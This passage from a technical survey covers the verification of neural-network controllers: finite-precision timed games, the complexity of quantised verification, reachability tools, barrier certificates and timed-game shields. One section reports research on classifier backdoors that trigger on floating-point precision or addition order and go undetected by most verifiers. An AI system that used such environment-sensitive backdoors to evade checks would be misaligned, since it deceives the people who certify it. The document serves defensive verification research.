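Finite precision can also erase differences in cost. If the machine halts within N steps, Guilmant and colleagues guarantee a value of at least 64 + 11/(12 · 30^(5N)). The guaranteed gap above 64 is about 4 · 10⁻⁸ for N = 1, 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁵ for N = 2 and 10⁻³⁷ for N = 5. Near 64, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 1.4 · 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so they cannot represent the guaranteed gap for N = 2. The true gap can be much larger, but rounding a single wait by half a nanosecond can raise Min's cost by 1.5 · 10⁻⁸.

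To find out whether a program halts within 22 steps, it is easier to run the program than to solve a game. The engineer is therefore right about this construction.

### Games with a fixed tick

If every wait is a whole number of ticks and every clock has an upper limit, the game has finitely many configurations, and each move between them has a fixed weight. Vialard and Ouaknine note that the value problem is decidable for such finite games, which they call min-cost reachability games. If no weight is negative, value iteration needs at most as many rounds as there are configurations, because Min never benefits from revisiting a configuration.

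For the warehouse robot, whose real-time value is 14⅓, different ticks give these results:

| Tick | Best departure (minute) | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 16 |
| 1/2 minute | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1/10 minute | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| 1/60 minute (one second) | 4/3 | 14⅓ |
| 1/100 minute | 1.33 | 14.35 |

The one-second tick is exact because the ideal departure time, minute 4/3, falls on a whole second, while the finer tick of 1/100 minute misses it slightly. The robot loses up to 5 units for each minute it leaves early and up to 4 for each minute it leaves late, so a small tick can cause only a small error.

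That is not true of every game. Suppose both clocks start at 0. Max waits for d minutes, with 0 < d < 1, and resets y. Min can then go to the goal with weight 0 while x > 1 and y < 1, or go there immediately with weight 10. In real time, x passes 1 exactly d minutes before y reaches 1, so Min can always act in between and the value is 0. With ticks, Max waits for a single tick. No tick then falls strictly between the two events, so Min has to take the move with weight 10. The tick game therefore has the wrong value, 10, whether a tick lasts a nanosecond or half a minute. If we swap the players' roles and the two weights, the tick game has value 0 although the real-time value is 10.

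Rounding a wait causes trouble when it moves the clocks into a different region, where different transitions are available. If both players can always round to a nearby tick without leaving the region, and the number of waits is bounded, the error shrinks as the tick gets shorter. For time-bounded games, this follows from Vialard and Ouaknine's bound on how fast the value can change within a region, because each rounded wait then changes the cost by at most a fixed multiple of the tick length.

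The robot's processor acts only on ticks, but the traffic around it can act between them. A model that restricts both to the same ticks can therefore underestimate the worst-case cost. It is safer to use the tick game only to find a controller, and then compute that controller's worst-case cost against an environment that can act at any moment. This works because a controller that acts only on ticks is still a legal strategy in the real-time game.

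### Networks with limited time or precision

*On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) studies how limiting time or precision affects the reachability problem for piecewise affine closed loops. The problem is to decide whether some state in a starting region leads to a state in a target region, under a continuous map that keeps every state variable between 0 and 1. Without limits on time or precision, this is undecidable for two or more variables.

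**With at most T steps, the problem is NP-complete.** The input size here grows with T itself, not with its number of digits. A certifier can compute T steps from a single known starting state, so the difficulty lies in choosing that state. The proof uses the subset-sum problem. The digits of one variable encode which numbers to pick, and each step reads one digit and adds the corresponding number to a running total if it is picked. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the starting state that encodes "yes, no, yes" reaches the target region. Finding a bad starting state is therefore as hard as finding the right subset.

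If states are rounded to multiples of 2⁻ⁿ after every step, and the input size grows with n, the problem is PSPACE-complete even with no limit on the number of steps. It is in PSPACE because a rounded state takes only about n bits per variable, so an algorithm can store the current state and a step counter, and stop once it has taken more steps than there are states. It is PSPACE-hard because the rounded map can simulate any program whose memory is no larger than its input.

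Rounding thus removes the undecidability, but it also changes the system, so a rounded map may reach states that the exact one never reaches. This is less of a concern for the robust systems that Blanc studies, in which small enough errors never make an unreachable target reachable. Reachability in these systems can be decided by running two searches in parallel. One follows the exact states until it finds the target, if the target is reachable, and the other tries smaller and smaller errors until it can rule the target out.

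For polynomially robust systems, errors of 2^(−q(k)), where q is a polynomial, are harmless for states that take k bits to write down. Earlier work showed that polynomial memory is enough to decide reachability for a broad class of these systems. Blanc proves that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, so it remains computationally hard even though robustness makes it decidable.

### Why the network construction lasts longer

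The network that simulates a two-counter machine needs an unlimited range as well as exact arithmetic, because it stores each counter as an ordinary whole number. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so a counter that reaches 2²⁴ stays there when the network adds 1.

The network for the small four-instruction machine adds four copies of each counter before subtracting three, so it is exact as long as four times the counter is at most 2²⁴. A counter rises by at most 1 per round, so the network is correct for at least four million rounds. In 64-bit floating point, it is correct for more than 2 · 10¹⁵ rounds, which would take about 70,000 years at a thousand rounds a second.

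In the same 64-bit format, the clock construction works for only 22 steps because it encodes the step count and both counters in one fraction. The neural construction can keep working for longer than any device running it will last. Finite precision still makes its behaviour decidable in principle, but the construction would reach the limit too late for this to help a certifier.

### Finite but too large to search

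Small controllers often use 16-bit fixed-point numbers, a format that *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) gives as an example for microcontrollers. Suppose the robot's closed loop has four 16-bit state variables: two clocks, the battery charge and the position in the aisle. They have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about 1.8 · 10¹⁹. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would take 585 years to check them all, or 38 million years if there were a fifth variable.

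Tick games grow the same way. With a nanosecond tick and two clocks that run up to 2 seconds, each location has about 4 · 10¹⁸ pairs of clock readings.

A certifier can hope to do better than listing every state. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, work out how hard this is for a single decision by a ReLU network. The answer depends on how the network arrives and how the certifier describes the permitted inputs and the outputs to look for:

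| What the certifier receives | Linear inequalities | Conditions on individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| network with exact fractions | NP-complete | |
| network already rounded to a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| exact network and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| exact network and a floating-point format with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
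| exact network and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

Rounding doesn't make the problem easier, because the hardness proof needs only the numbers 0, 1 and ½ and enough bits to count the parts of a logical formula. Almost any number format provides these, so the proof still holds when precision is too coarse for the clock construction to work.

Rounding alone also does not make the problem harder. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that a version of it is PSPACE-hard, and according to Alsmann and colleagues, many readers attributed this to rounding. The table shows that the problem becomes harder only when there are conditions on individual bits and the number format is part of the input. A million-bit format takes only a few characters to specify, but writing down even one suspicious network input in such a format can take exponentially more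 space. This does not matter for a chip with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, where the problem is NP-complete with or without conditions on bits.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most tools for verifying networks model them with real numbers and ignore number formats. A verifier is sound if the network has every property that the verifier confirms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network but unsound for the program that actually runs.

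The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The result also depends on the precision. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 with 32 bits and 1 with 64. Libraries and graphics processors rearrange long sums for speed, and the order can change from one run to the next.

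Szász and colleagues used such sums to build neurons that detect where the network is running, and connected them to a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. One version recognised 98.11% of the test images with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. In another version, the order of additions triggered the backdoor. On the same graphics processor and software library, that version recognised 0.11% of the images when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

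They then gave the networks to eight well-known verifiers. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on precision. All eight found the easiest of the three backdoors that depend on order, four found the next hardest, and none found the hardest.

An attacker designed these networks to mislead, and the hardest backdoor was never triggered in any of the environments tested. The experiment shows that the verifiers' guarantees do not cover deployed code, but it does not measure how often an honestly trained network would violate one. A verifier can obtain valid bounds if the deployed program always adds in the same order and the verifier computes intervals in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules.

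Another option is to verify the program itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose tools for checking C programs on 912 problems, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. One problem concerns SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows, but whose 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

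On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. On the rest, they ran out of time or memory or stopped without a verdict. CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but also reported 121 errors that did not exist. PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. ESBMC solved 162 and made no mistakes.

The tools did worst on the benchmark problems most relevant to learned controllers. These are 296 problems about three networks trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart, fly in formation and dock a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of them and the other seven tools solved none, although the networks have only two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

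While building the benchmark, Manino and colleagues also compared results on ordinary networks, which nobody had tampered with. Verifiers that reason about real numbers had found violations in 208 of the problems, and 206 of these also occurred in the C code. The two kinds of arithmetic therefore seem to agree most of the time on such networks, at least about violations. The comparison does not test whether the properties that those verifiers proved also hold in the code.

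### Leaving room for rounding errors

A certifier can also combine the two approaches by proving over the real numbers that the controller is safe even if its output is wrong by up to δ, and then generating code whose error is provably at most δ. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this for closed loops that run forever.

Their introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v towards the wall, and the rule allows any v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0. This rule is safe over the real numbers. But when the robot is touching the wall, the only permitted speed is exactly 0, and any error that makes the speed positive pushes it into the wall. Stopping earlier does not help, because a robot that cannot reverse still creeps forward whenever an error makes its speed slightly positive. The rule has to change to let the robot back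 away.

Teuber and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player chooses speeds and an opponent adds errors. A rule is robust if the first player can always choose a permitted speed that stays safe whatever the error. This resembles the timed games in which Max disturbs Min's waits, but the errors here have a fixed maximum size and need not shrink towards zero.

With T = 1, one controller that passes the test sets the speed to

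v = 9.5 − 1/(0.01 · (p + 10)).

At the wall, where p = 0, this gives −0.5, so the robot backs away. If the sensor reports 0.25 instead of 0 and the computed speed is also 0.25 too high, the speed is about −0.006, which is still away from the wall. Because the proof allows for errors of this size, the code can use low-precision arithmetic. A version with at most 17 bits per number takes 30 processor cycles, compared with 68 for a 32-bit version.

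The same analysis exposed a flaw in a published safety proof for adaptive cruise control. The proof allowed a car to get so close to the one in front that only full braking would prevent a crash, and assumed the car would brake at exactly the maximum rate. Any rounding error in the command could make the braking slightly too weak. After correcting the rule, Teuber and colleagues verified a network with 256 ReLU neurons. Allowing for errors raised the verification time from 2 minutes to 9, and generating the code took another hour and a half.

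They also verified two networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. These choose from a short list of instructions, so near the border between two choices a tiny error can change the advice. No number format prevents this, so the proof has to show that both pieces of advice are safe wherever an error could swap them. Verification took 27 minutes for one network and 19 for the other, compared with 19 and 16 minutes when errors were not considered. When every variable had the same number of bits, the code needed 42-bit numbers to stay within the permitted error.

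## Verifying a learned controller directly: bounded horizons and inductive certificates

No algorithm can decide for every network and plant whether the closed loop ever reaches a bad state, but a certifier usually has only one network to check. There are two main ways to prove it safe. One is to compute every state the loop could reach within a fixed number of rounds. The other, which proves safety for all time, is to find a set of states that contains every starting state and no bad ones, and that the loop can never leave.

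### One round with intervals

Suppose a robot approaches a mark on the floor. Let x be the distance in metres it still has to go, so that x is negative once it has passed the mark. There is a wall at x = −1. Every half second, a network with two ReLU neurons reads x and sets the velocity to

u = max{−x, 0} − max{x, 0},

which equals −x. Half a second later, the robot is at x + 0.5u. It therefore halves its distance every round and never passes the mark. A verification tool has to establish this from the weights, for every starting position between 0.8 and 1.2.

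Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. For these starting positions, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0.8 and 1.2, so u lies between −1.2 and −0.8. The tool therefore computes a range for the next position from 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 to 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, while the true range is 0.4 to 0.6. The tool's range is wider because it combines the position 0.8 with the command for position 1.2, which can't happen.

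| Round | Interval from the tool | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.55 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.15 |
| 4 | −0.95 to 1.075 | 0.05 to 0.075 |
| 5 | −1.49 to 1.55 | 0.025 to 0.038 |

The tool's interval grows by half every round, while the true range halves. In round 5 the interval includes the wall, so the tool can no longer prove safety, although the robot is within four centimetres of the mark. Such an interval is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every reachable state and possibly others. If it avoids the bad states, the loop is safe; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

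Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, describe the same problem in tools that analyse the network and the plant separately. Each analysis may be accurate, but their combination becomes loose after a few control steps. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the whole loop as one function of the starting state and use a limit K on how fast it can change. After three rounds, a robot that starts at 0.8 is at 0.1, and one that starts at 1.2 is at 0.15. If K = 0.2, no start in between can lead to a position below

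(0.1 + 0.15)/2 − 0.2 · (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.085.

Two simulations therefore cover infinitely many starting positions, provided that K really is an upper limit.

### Linear bounds and splitting

A more common remedy is to keep formulas instead of numbers. If the tool records that u = −x, it can compute the next position as x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which removes the spurious combinations.

This is exact as long as each neuron stays on one side of its bend. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, no single linear formula equals max{z, 0}, so the tool encloses it between two. One valid choice is

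0 ≤ max{z, 0} ≤ 0.75z + 0.75.

The enclosure is loosest near the bend. If it is too loose for a proof, the tool can use a method called branch and bound. It splits the problem into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, and the neuron is exactly linear in each. It then bounds each case and splits again only where the result is still inconclusive.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this method to the whole loop. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, copies the network and the plant once for each time step and joins the copies into one graph. It also encloses the plant's nonlinear terms, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, between linear formulas. It can then split into cases on a neuron's input or a state variable at any time step, using gradients to estimate which split will tighten the final bound most. The cases cover every possible run of the loop, so proving all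 of them proves the original claim.

Splitting in the middle of a run is new compared with tools for single networks, which can split only the inputs or the neurons. In a test with 96 cases, it produced a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states did, but took 15 to 25% longer.

The shape of the stored sets also introduces error. If a tool stores each set as an upright box and the plant turns that box by 45 degrees, the next upright box must be about 1.4 times as wide to contain it. Ten such turns make the box 32 times as wide. CLIPPER stores boxes, while its closest competitor, CORA, uses shapes that can have slanted sides. This probably explains why CORA is faster when a vehicle changes direction.

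### How far the tools get

Akinwande and colleagues tested 12 problems from a yearly competition. In four of them, sampling suggested that the controller violates its requirement. The other eight were:

| Task | State variables | Steps (total time) | Hidden layers × neurons | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 (5 s) | 5 × 20 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| steady a cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 (20 s) | 3 × 100 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
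| drive a car to a target | 4 | 50 (10 s) | 1 × 500 | 79 s | 13 s |
| turn a rigid body | 6 | 30 (3 s) | 3 × 64 | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| steer around an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 (6 s) | 2 × 64 | 865 s | 265 s |
| steer around an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 (6 s) | 2 × 64 | 106 s | 7 s |
| bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 50 (5 s) | 3 × 64 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
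| dock a spacecraft | 4 | 40 (40 s) | 2 × 256 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Two older tools, which encode every neuron exactly, took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the car task and could not handle most of the other tasks.

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the competition's latest results. Four tools took part, and most of them analyse the plant's continuous motion instead of single steps. Analysing continuous motion, CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. The spacecraft task remained unsolved. Its speed limit depends on the distance from the docking target, a nonlinear requirement that no other task has. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft obeys this limit only after halving the range of initial velocities. CORA verified a pole-balancing task, but only with each side of the starting region cut to 40% of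 its length.

None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become two to four times faster on several of them.

How a network was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. The two obstacle-avoiding networks have the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of uncertain states and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2 seconds and the point-trained one in 412 seconds. An engineer who expects to need a proof should therefore consider verification before training the network.

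### The motion between two commands

A proof that considers the state only at each time step can miss a collision between steps. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 0.2 metres away, and the controller decelerates it at 2 metres per second squared for one second. Ignoring the wall, the robot's position after t seconds is t − t² metres. A tool that checks only whole seconds would miss the collision, because the position is 0 at the beginning and end of the second but 0.25 metres, beyond the wall, after half a second.

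CLIPPER's proofs cover single steps and replace the plant's motion with the forward Euler approximation, which holds each quantity's rate of change at its value from the start of the step. Most of the competition tools instead enclose the entire motion between commands.

The competition's pendulum task shows how much such choices matter. A network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons has to bring a pendulum within a given angle in half a second and keep it there for another half second. The result depends on the timing model:

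- If the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds and the motor holds it until the next, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that the controller succeeds.
- If the network adjusts its command continuously, a fourth tool, immrax, finds a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late.
- In the Euler version, sampling also finds a violation.

In the Euler version, a torque changes the speed in one step but the angle only in the next. This lag may be enough to make the controller miss a deadline only ten steps away.

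A faster controller can be harder to verify. If a tool enlarges its set of reachable states by 1 centimetre at every control step, it adds 1 centimetre per second at one command per second and 10 centimetres per second at ten commands per second. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note that raising the control frequency usually improves performance but shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe.

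One method handles the extreme case, a network that acts continuously, and was tested on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. The method divides the possible positions and headings into small cells. In each cell it replaces the network with a linear formula plus an error margin, then computes which cells the aircraft could enter next. These transitions form a finite graph. If no path leads from the starting cells to an unsafe one, the aircraft is safe for all time. A second network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the proof covers only images that this second network can produce.

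### A proof that covers all time

The graph of cells is one way to obtain a set that the loop can never leave. Another is to describe the set with a formula, usually called a barrier function. For a loop that takes a state s to the next state s′, a function b is a barrier function if it meets three conditions:

1. b(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s.
2. b(s) < 0 for every bad state s.
3. Whenever b(s) ≥ 0, also b(s′) ≥ 0.

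The loop starts where b is at least 0 and, by the third condition, stays there in every later round, so it never reaches a bad state. This is a proof by induction, so such a function is called an inductive certificate.

For the robot approaching the mark, one such function is

b(x) = 2 − x − max{1.5 − 2x, 0}.

It is at least 0 exactly when x lies between −0.5 and 2. This range includes all the starting positions and excludes the wall. It remains to show that a robot in this range is still in it one round later. Plain intervals are enough if we split the range into three pieces:

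| Current position | Velocity | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.25 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | −2 to −1 | 0 to 1.5 |

Every interval in the last column lies between −0.5 and 2, so the robot will never hit the wall. The same crude arithmetic failed in round 5 when we followed the robot through time. Here we apply it to only one round, so errors cannot accumulate.

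A similar certificate can show that a controller stays within an energy budget. Give each situation s a number V(s) ≥ 0, and check that for every move the environment can make,

V(s) ≥ energy used in this step + V(s′).

Adding up these inequalities shows that the robot never uses more than V(s) from situation s onwards. For the warehouse robot that leaves its dock at minute 1.3, suitable values of V are 14.5 in the dock at the start, 8 at the junction, 8 on the ramp, 7.7 in the level aisle and 0 at the hatch. Going from the dock to the junction, for example, uses 6.5 units, and 14.5 ≥ 6.5 + 8. An inspector can confirm a budget of 14.5 by checking five inequalities, one for each move.

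### Why this does not contradict undecidability

For ReLU networks and piecewise affine plants, an algorithm can always check whether a given ReLU network b is a barrier function, because all three conditions concern at most one round. Whether the loop is safe is undecidable, however, and a safe loop may have no barrier function of this form.

Some safe loops have no barrier function that is a ReLU network with rational weights. If every safe loop had one, a program could list all such networks and test them one by one while also simulating the loop from its starting state. Eventually, either the simulation would reach a bad state or the program would find a barrier function, so the program could decide whether any given loop is safe. This is impossible because some loops simulate two-counter machines, and no program can decide safety for all of those.

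A certificate may exist but be useless in practice. In the earlier one-variable loop that alternates between 4/21 and 10/21, an interval of safe states would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 every round, so no such interval exists. A certificate for this loop would have to consist of isolated points, and even the slightest rounding error would move the state off them.

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls finding the certificate the central practical problem of the approach. A common method is to train a second network as the certificate. A verifier looks for states where the candidate violates a condition, and training continues with those states included until the verifier finds no more. This process may never end, but if it does, the final check alone is the proof, so the certifier doesn't need to trust the training.

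### Checking neural certificates

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the controller, the plant and the certificate into a single function F, then checks whether F(s) > 0 for every state s in a box. The verifier computes a linear lower bound on F and finds the minimum of that bound over the box, which is easy because the bound is linear. If the minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and checks each of them. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once.

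The verifier they use, α,β-CROWN, came first among 13 tools in the 2026 competition for single networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so the scoring favoured leaving uncertain problems open. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the size of the certificate problems. One group had 2 to 6 inputs and networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another, about whether a controlled system settles at a resting point, had 6 inputs and 275 parameters. Certificates for control are still small compared with the image networks in the same competition, some of which had tens of millions of parameters.

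For a plant that moves continuously, there is no next round, and the third condition becomes a limit on how fast b may fall. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, require that wherever b ≥ 0, some permitted command achieves

rate of change of b ≥ −α · b,

and set α = 1 in their experiments. If b is the distance to a wall in metres, this means that a robot 2 metres away may approach at no more than 2 metres per second, and a robot at the wall may not approach at all.

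This condition shows that every state has a safe command, but not that a particular network outputs it. To answer question 1, whether this controller meets its requirement, the certifier has to substitute the network's own command into the inequality.

The rate of change depends on the slope of b, so Vertovec and colleagues extended linear bounds on a network's output to its slope. Their method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and splits inconclusive regions at their longest edge. It verified all six test problems on an older graphics card. A network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for the general-purpose solver dReal. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The number of neurons is a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof, since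 the hardest problem used a network with only two layers of 64 neurons but needed three million regions and 36 minutes.

### What each proof assumes

All these methods need a model of the plant, and some allow for bounded errors in it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, also allow for errors in the controller's estimate of the system's state, such as those caused by an unreliable camera. They fix the controller, treat the disturbances and sensing errors as an opponent's choices, and compute how close the system can come to failure within a set time. Fixing the controller makes this a one-player problem, as it did for the weighted timed game.

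| Method | Plant model | When the network acts | How long the proof holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | Euler steps with bounded disturbances | once per step | 10 to 50 steps |
| CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, in Sasaki and colleagues | mostly differential equations | at fixed intervals | 1 to 40 seconds |
| ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues | differential equations | continuously | all time |
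| Lin and colleagues | differential equations with bounded disturbances and sensing errors | continuously | a fixed time |
| Vertovec and colleagues | differential equations | continuously, with a suitable command | all time |

These models leave out the time a network needs to compute. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, for example, the network reads the state at the start of a control period and its command applies immediately. On a real processor, the command arrives later, sometimes after the next period has begun.

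### Late and missing commands

A certifier can include missed deadlines by treating them as choices of the environment. Suppose the robot approaching the mark keeps its last velocity whenever a new command fails to arrive. If the last command came at position x, the robot's position at the end of each half-second period is:

| Missed deadlines in a row | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x |
| 1 | 0 |
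| 2 | −0.5x |
| 3 | −x |

From a start at 1.2, three missed deadlines in a row send the robot into the wall at −1. With at most two in a row, it is always safe, and the range from −0.6 to 1.2 is a certificate. If a command arrives when the robot is at any position x in this range, the positions 0.5x, 0 and −0.5x are in the range too. The robot moves in a straight line between these positions, so it stays in the range between commands.

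The certificate from −0.5 to 2 no longer works because it assumed that every command arrives on time. A robot that receives a command at position 2 and then misses two deadlines ends up at the wall, at −1.

A command that arrives on time may still be based on an old reading. If each velocity depends on the position half a second earlier, a robot that has been standing at 1 moves to 0.5, then 0, then −0.25, whereas with current readings it would never have passed the mark. The next position depends on both the current and previous positions, so a certificate has to describe pairs of positions. If the delay varies, the third condition has to hold for every delay that could occur.

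As in the games with delayed actions, each pending command adds a state variable, so the check takes much more computation when delays are long. Five pending commands would more than double the number of state variables in most of the benchmark tasks.

The proof then depends on the hardware. A certificate that tolerates two missed deadlines in a row is valid only if the processor never misses three in a row, which cannot be determined from the network's weights. The manufacturer has to show this separately, with a bound on how long the computation can take on that processor while its other programs are running.

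## Surrounding a learned controller with a timed-game shield

A proof about one network may not hold after retraining, so each new version has to be verified again. A shield avoids this by standing between the controller and the plant and letting an action through only if it is on a list of safe ones. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out, a shield depends on the controller's inputs and outputs, not on the details of the learning algorithm. If the safety requirement concerns only locations and clocks, an engineer can compute the shield exactly by solving an unweighted timed game, which is possible with any number of clocks.

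### The most permissive safe strategy

In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), Bloem, Jensen and colleagues build such shields with UPPAAL Tiga. The engineer describes the permitted behaviour as a timed automaton with an error location. Tiga represents clock readings by zones and computes the winning region, the set of all states from which the controller can avoid the error location forever. The shield permits exactly the actions and waits that keep the game in this region.

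For the warehouse robot, we drop the energy costs and add an error location, which the game enters if x passes 2 before the robot reaches the hatch. The result is short:

| Location | Clock x | The shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | below 2 | waiting or leaving |
| Dock | exactly 2 | leaving |
| Ramp or level aisle | below 2 | waiting |
| Ramp or level aisle | exactly 2 | entering the hatch |

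This strategy is the most permissive one because it includes every choice that any safe strategy could make. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) shows that games with a safety requirement always have such a strategy. Games that only require reaching the goal eventually, with no deadline, may not have one. The robot could wait an hour or a year before leaving, but not forever, so there is no largest set of permitted waits. The deadline turns delivery into a safety requirement, provided that the robot can't keep the clock from reaching minute 2 by taking infinitely many actions before then.

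Bloem and colleagues describe two ways to attach a shield. A pre-shield sends the controller a list of permitted choices and updates it when the clocks enter a new zone. In the dock, the list is "wait, leave" until x = 2, when the shield removes "wait". A post-shield lets the controller choose and replaces only choices that would take the system out of the winning region. It also acts when the controller takes too long to choose. If the robot's network has produced no command by x = 2, the post-shield sends the robot out of the dock.

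After the shield corrects an action, a controller with internal memory may be out of step with the plant. Bloem and colleagues can guarantee that the shield returns control within a fixed time, but only after a single temporary fault of a kind the engineer has modelled. Covering every fault of a given kind may need exponentially many models. A network that reads the complete state at every decision does not fall out of step in this way, because it has no internal memory.

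### Learning under the safe strategy

The robot's shield permits departures with very different energy costs. UPPAAL Stratego searches among them by reinforcement learning. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, describe the steps:

1. The engineer models the plant with costs and with probabilities for the environment's moves.
2. The tool discards the probabilities, which leaves a timed game, and Tiga computes a safe strategy for it.
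3. The tool restricts the original model to the choices this strategy permits.
4. Reinforcement learning simulates the restricted model and looks for the permitted choices with the lowest expected cost.

Expected cost is not the worst-case cost that defines the value of a weighted timed game, and the two can favour different controllers. Suppose the traffic sends the robot to the ramp with probability p. A departure at minute t then has the expected cost

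9 + 12p + (4 − 9p) · t.

If p is 1/2, waiting lowers this cost, so a perfect learner leaves at minute 2. It uses 14 units on average but 17 if the traffic chooses the level aisle. If p is 0.4, a perfect learner leaves immediately and uses 13.8 units on average and 21 at worst. Leaving at minute 4/3, which guarantees 14⅓ units, is optimal on average only when p is 4/9.

The learner may also miss the best average because it sees only finitely many simulated runs. Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024) apply the same workflow to driving in *CommonUppRoad* and warn that learning under a safe strategy does not guarantee that a car reaches its destination. A permissive strategy may let the car wait at a junction until the planning period ends, and training may fail to remove this behaviour.

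In ten driving scenarios with a horizon of ten time units, computing the safe strategy took between 0.05 and 29 seconds, and learning under it took between 1 and 25 seconds. When Gu and colleagues lengthened the horizon, the time to compute the safe strategy grew exponentially and the learning time grew linearly. Computing the safe strategy therefore limits the size of the model.

### Safe with any network

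Safety follows by induction on the moves of the game. The game starts in the winning region. Every choice the shield permits keeps it there, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits at least one choice from every state in the region. The error location lies outside the region, so the game never reaches it. This argument does not depend on the network, so a network that simulates a two-counter machine, or one with random weights, is as safe under the shield as a trained one.

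The shield makes it unnecessary to determine whether such a network would ever reach a bad state on its own, which remains undecidable. It plays a role similar to an inductive certificate, but it enforces the inductive condition at each step instead of proving that the network already satisfies it.

Bloem and colleagues tested shields on simulated platoons in which a learned controller drives every car except the leader. The reward is higher when the cars stay close together, and a gap of 5 metres or less counts as a crash. For each platoon size, they ran 1,000 simulations:

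| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward, shield added after training | Reward, shield during and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

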